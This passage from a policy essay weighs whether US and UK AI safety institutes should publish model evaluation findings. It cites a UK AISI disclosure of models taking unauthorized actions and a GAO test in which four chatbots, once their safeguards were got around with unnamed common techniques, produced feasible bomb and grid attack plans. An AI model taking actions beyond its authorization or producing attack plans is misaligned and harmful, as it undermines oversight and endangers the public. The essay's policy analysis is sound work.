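There is also a case for publishing nothing, because silence about only some models can reveal a finding. CAISI could prevent this by ceasing publication entirely or by publishing the same few facts about every model a fixed time after its release. It has apparently done neither. After the Kimi K3 assessment, outsiders have reason to draw conclusions from a long silence about an American model, and those conclusions may be wrong.

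#### Unrepaired flaws

Few of the administration's critics want software flaws published before users can install a repair, which would be hard to defend. Protect Democracy asked for rules and names, and the coalition of more than two dozen groups asked for the "parameters of the process". A government can keep the nine flaws Heron found confidential and still publish the fact that Heron found flaws.

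CISA made this kind of disclosure in August, when it published results from test break-ins at two organizations that run critical infrastructure. Its testers took full control of the main network at both, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). One security team stopped the first intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue. Any company can learn from this that alerts are of little use unless somebody acts on them. Publishing AI findings calls for more caution, though, because a weakness in one company's network mostly endangers that company, while a trick that defeats Heron's safeguards works for anyone with an account.

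### Would companies share less?

If CAISI and UK AISI published their findings, they could lose the trust on which their voluntary access depends. If CAISI published an embarrassing result about Heron a week before Alder sold shares to the public, Alder could decide to give it much less access next time. Officials would then know less about the next model, and the public might be no better informed.

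Events in Britain offer some support for this worry. UK AISI disclosed the unauthorized actions in the summer, and in September Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. But Anthropic gave no reason, and the disclosure may not have been why. OpenAI's model was in the same disclosure, and OpenAI still let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI had less to resent, though, because its model took only two of the 19 actions, while Anthropic's took 17. Two companies that acted differently are too few to show how publication affects cooperation.

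Governments and companies can reduce the risk by agreeing on terms before the tests begin. NIST published its summary of the o1 tests less than two weeks after OpenAI released the model, and OpenAI went on working with both institutes. Anthropic's deal with METR goes further by letting METR publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes. Companies also benefit when a credible outsider publicly reports that their safeguards work, because this can reassure customers.

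A law requiring testing would stop companies from threatening to withhold their models, but Alder could still hand over Heron as required and keep quiet about the weaknesses its own engineers had found.

### Would outsiders catch mistakes?

The Gaither panel greatly overestimated Soviet strength, and secrecy kept most outside experts from challenging its figures. Government testers can make similar mistakes. They might use too little elicitation and conclude that a model is harmless, or set up a network much easier to attack than a real one.

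Supporters of secrecy can answer that outsiders cannot check a published score without the methods, test items and raw outputs, which are also the parts that would do the most harm if misused. A partial release can even make people overconfident, as when readers took the Nth Country Experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design. On this view, having a few cleared experts check everything is better than having thousands of people argue over a summary.

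That answer works well for scores but poorly for rules, which outsiders can check by reading them. Nolan, for example, noted that the framework in the leaked outline would exclude downloadable models, including the ones that reportedly worry Washington most, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. An official could reply that Moonshot would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review, and that CAISI assessed Kimi K3 before the framework existed. The administration could have had this debate in public before it finished the framework.

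People outside the federal government also have to make decisions that depend on its rules. Protect Democracy gave the court the examples of California legislators who had to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones, businesses making irreversible investments, and independent evaluators studying the same weaknesses as the government. The nonprofit wanted a fast ruling, so it had reason to make the need sound urgent. Still, a state legislator who cannot read the federal rules may easily duplicate or contradict them.

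### Would defenders be better prepared?

A hospital can speed up its repairs if it learns that Heron breaks into ordinary networks. A company choosing between AI products can avoid one with poor security. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited CAISI's published research on serious vulnerabilities in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. He thought the research helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

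Officials could instead warn the organizations at risk directly, without telling attackers. The executive order takes this approach by letting trusted partners get a model before its general release. Direct warnings can also contain more detail than a public announcement, so a private report on its own product is more useful to a software maker.

The weakness of this approach is that officials have to know whom to warn. According to the government, the approved partners came from AI companies' customer lists. A small hospital that buys nothing from Alder would presumably not be on Alder's list, even though criminals could use Heron against it. A public warning would reach that hospital. Criminals would read it too, but it would not tell them how to use Heron, and those who follow the AI industry would soon have heard about Heron anyway.

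### Would publication expose favoritism?

A bank with early access to a powerful model can strengthen its security and get months ahead of a competitor in learning to use the model. Officials who decide which organizations get early access can therefore reward friends and punish enemies.

In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has not earned the benefit of the doubt. He accuses it of setting companies against one another for favorable treatment and of retaliating against AI companies that limited how customers could use their technology. El-Mallawany told Marcus that secret terms and criteria were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Smaller AI developers fear that customers will prefer products that seem to have government approval. None of this proves that officials have favored anyone, but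 outsiders would have trouble finding out if they had.

The government answers that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which rival AI companies would like to read. Publishing the names would also create a security risk, because hackers could use them to learn where else they might steal an unreleased model. In April, unauthorized users reportedly got into Mythos through an outside contractor.

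Both reasons justify hiding the names before release, but not the criteria, which identify no customer or target. If the criteria were public, a water utility that officials turned down could argue that it qualified. The government could also publish the number of partners in each industry, or name the partners once the model is on general sale. An AI company might still object to naming its customers, but by then the list would be much less useful to a thief.

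### Proposals for partial disclosure

Lawmakers were already criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*). The administration could answer such critics without exposing secrets by publishing an unclassified document and keeping the sensitive details in a classified annex. For the review framework, the main document could explain who runs the reviews, how a company appeals and how officials choose partners, while the annex could contain the threshold.

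The Defense Science Board took a similar approach in 2013, and its public conclusions gave readers some context when the confidential list leaked. An annex is less useful when the agency that wants secrecy also decides what goes into it. The Office of the National Cyber Director reviewed 60 pages and concluded that it could release none of them. Such decisions have to be checked by someone else, such as an inspector general, a congressional committee or a judge who reads the withheld pages in private.

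Senator Ted Budd made a more modest request in a letter of 30 June, urging Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the administration's work on protecting infrastructure and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued mainly that published tests help other researchers and the American AI industry.

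Budd's wording would let officials withhold almost anything by declaring publication impossible. His example also concerned Chinese models, which the government has the least reason to keep quiet about. CAISI could do much of what he asked for by publishing reports like the one on Kimi K3. But if it published reports only on Chinese models, buyers could not tell whether an American product had the same weaknesses, and foreign readers might dismiss its work as advertising for American companies. His letter is more useful as evidence that the president's own party was not united behind the halt.

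Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI so that people can see and question the agency's work. A civilian agency would probably be more open than the NSA. But CAISI is already a civilian agency, and White House officials reportedly stopped it from publishing. Trahan's approach would work better if the law also specified what the agency must publish and when.

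The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) contains the most detailed proposal, which is to have federally funded research centers assess the NSA's evaluation standards. The Defense Department would appoint the centers, and candidates include the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does.

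These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, so using them would cost less than starting from nothing, though it would take more time. They do not depend on money from AI companies, so they have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. But they do depend on the government, and a center funded by the Defense Department might hesitate to tell a defense agency that its threshold is wrong. Because the centers would work in secret, the public would still have to trust the outcome.

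The published criteria would matter more to outsiders. They directly address the complaint about favoritism and would not reveal any test task, flaw or customer. It is hard to think of a good security reason to refuse to publish them, unless they described weak points in infrastructure.

### What the Government Accountability Office published

The White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, but it cannot give the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that order because GAO investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack, and it released its report on 18 November. According to the public summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours each.

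Two of the products gave information about making and setting off a bomb meant to kill many people, and the other two about attacking the electrical grid. The safeguards responded every time, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO got around them with common techniques. It checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but the products assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

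GAO named the four products but presented their results under randomly assigned labels, Platform A to D. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes the rest of the results table, in which the bomb plans named a hotel and a convention center in major cities with an exact date and time, and the grid plans named specific substations. The summary does not identify the buildings, cities or substations. The Wall Street Journal made a similar choice about FERC's critical substations in 2014.

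Most of this seems sensible. Readers learn that the danger is real and that safeguards failed, but would-be attackers learn little more than that common techniques work. Knowing this could encourage someone to keep trying after a refusal, but many users already knew that people could get around chatbots' safeguards. At least several months passed between the tests and publication, giving the companies time to fix their safeguards. GAO interviewed company officials, who generally promised to keep improving safety.

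The random labels are more debatable. They protect each company from embarrassment and keep an attacker from learning which product gave which kind of help. They also keep a school or an employer from choosing the safest product, though naming the products would not have produced a fair ranking, because each was tested on only one scenario. A customer might have avoided the product that planned a bombing and chosen another that would have done the same if asked.

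GAO could publish this much partly because it tested products that anyone could use. It did not need the companies' permission, so it had no early access to lose. But an agency that tests only public products cannot warn anyone about a model before its release. CAISI can give such warnings with the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests, and those companies have the most to lose from what it publishes.
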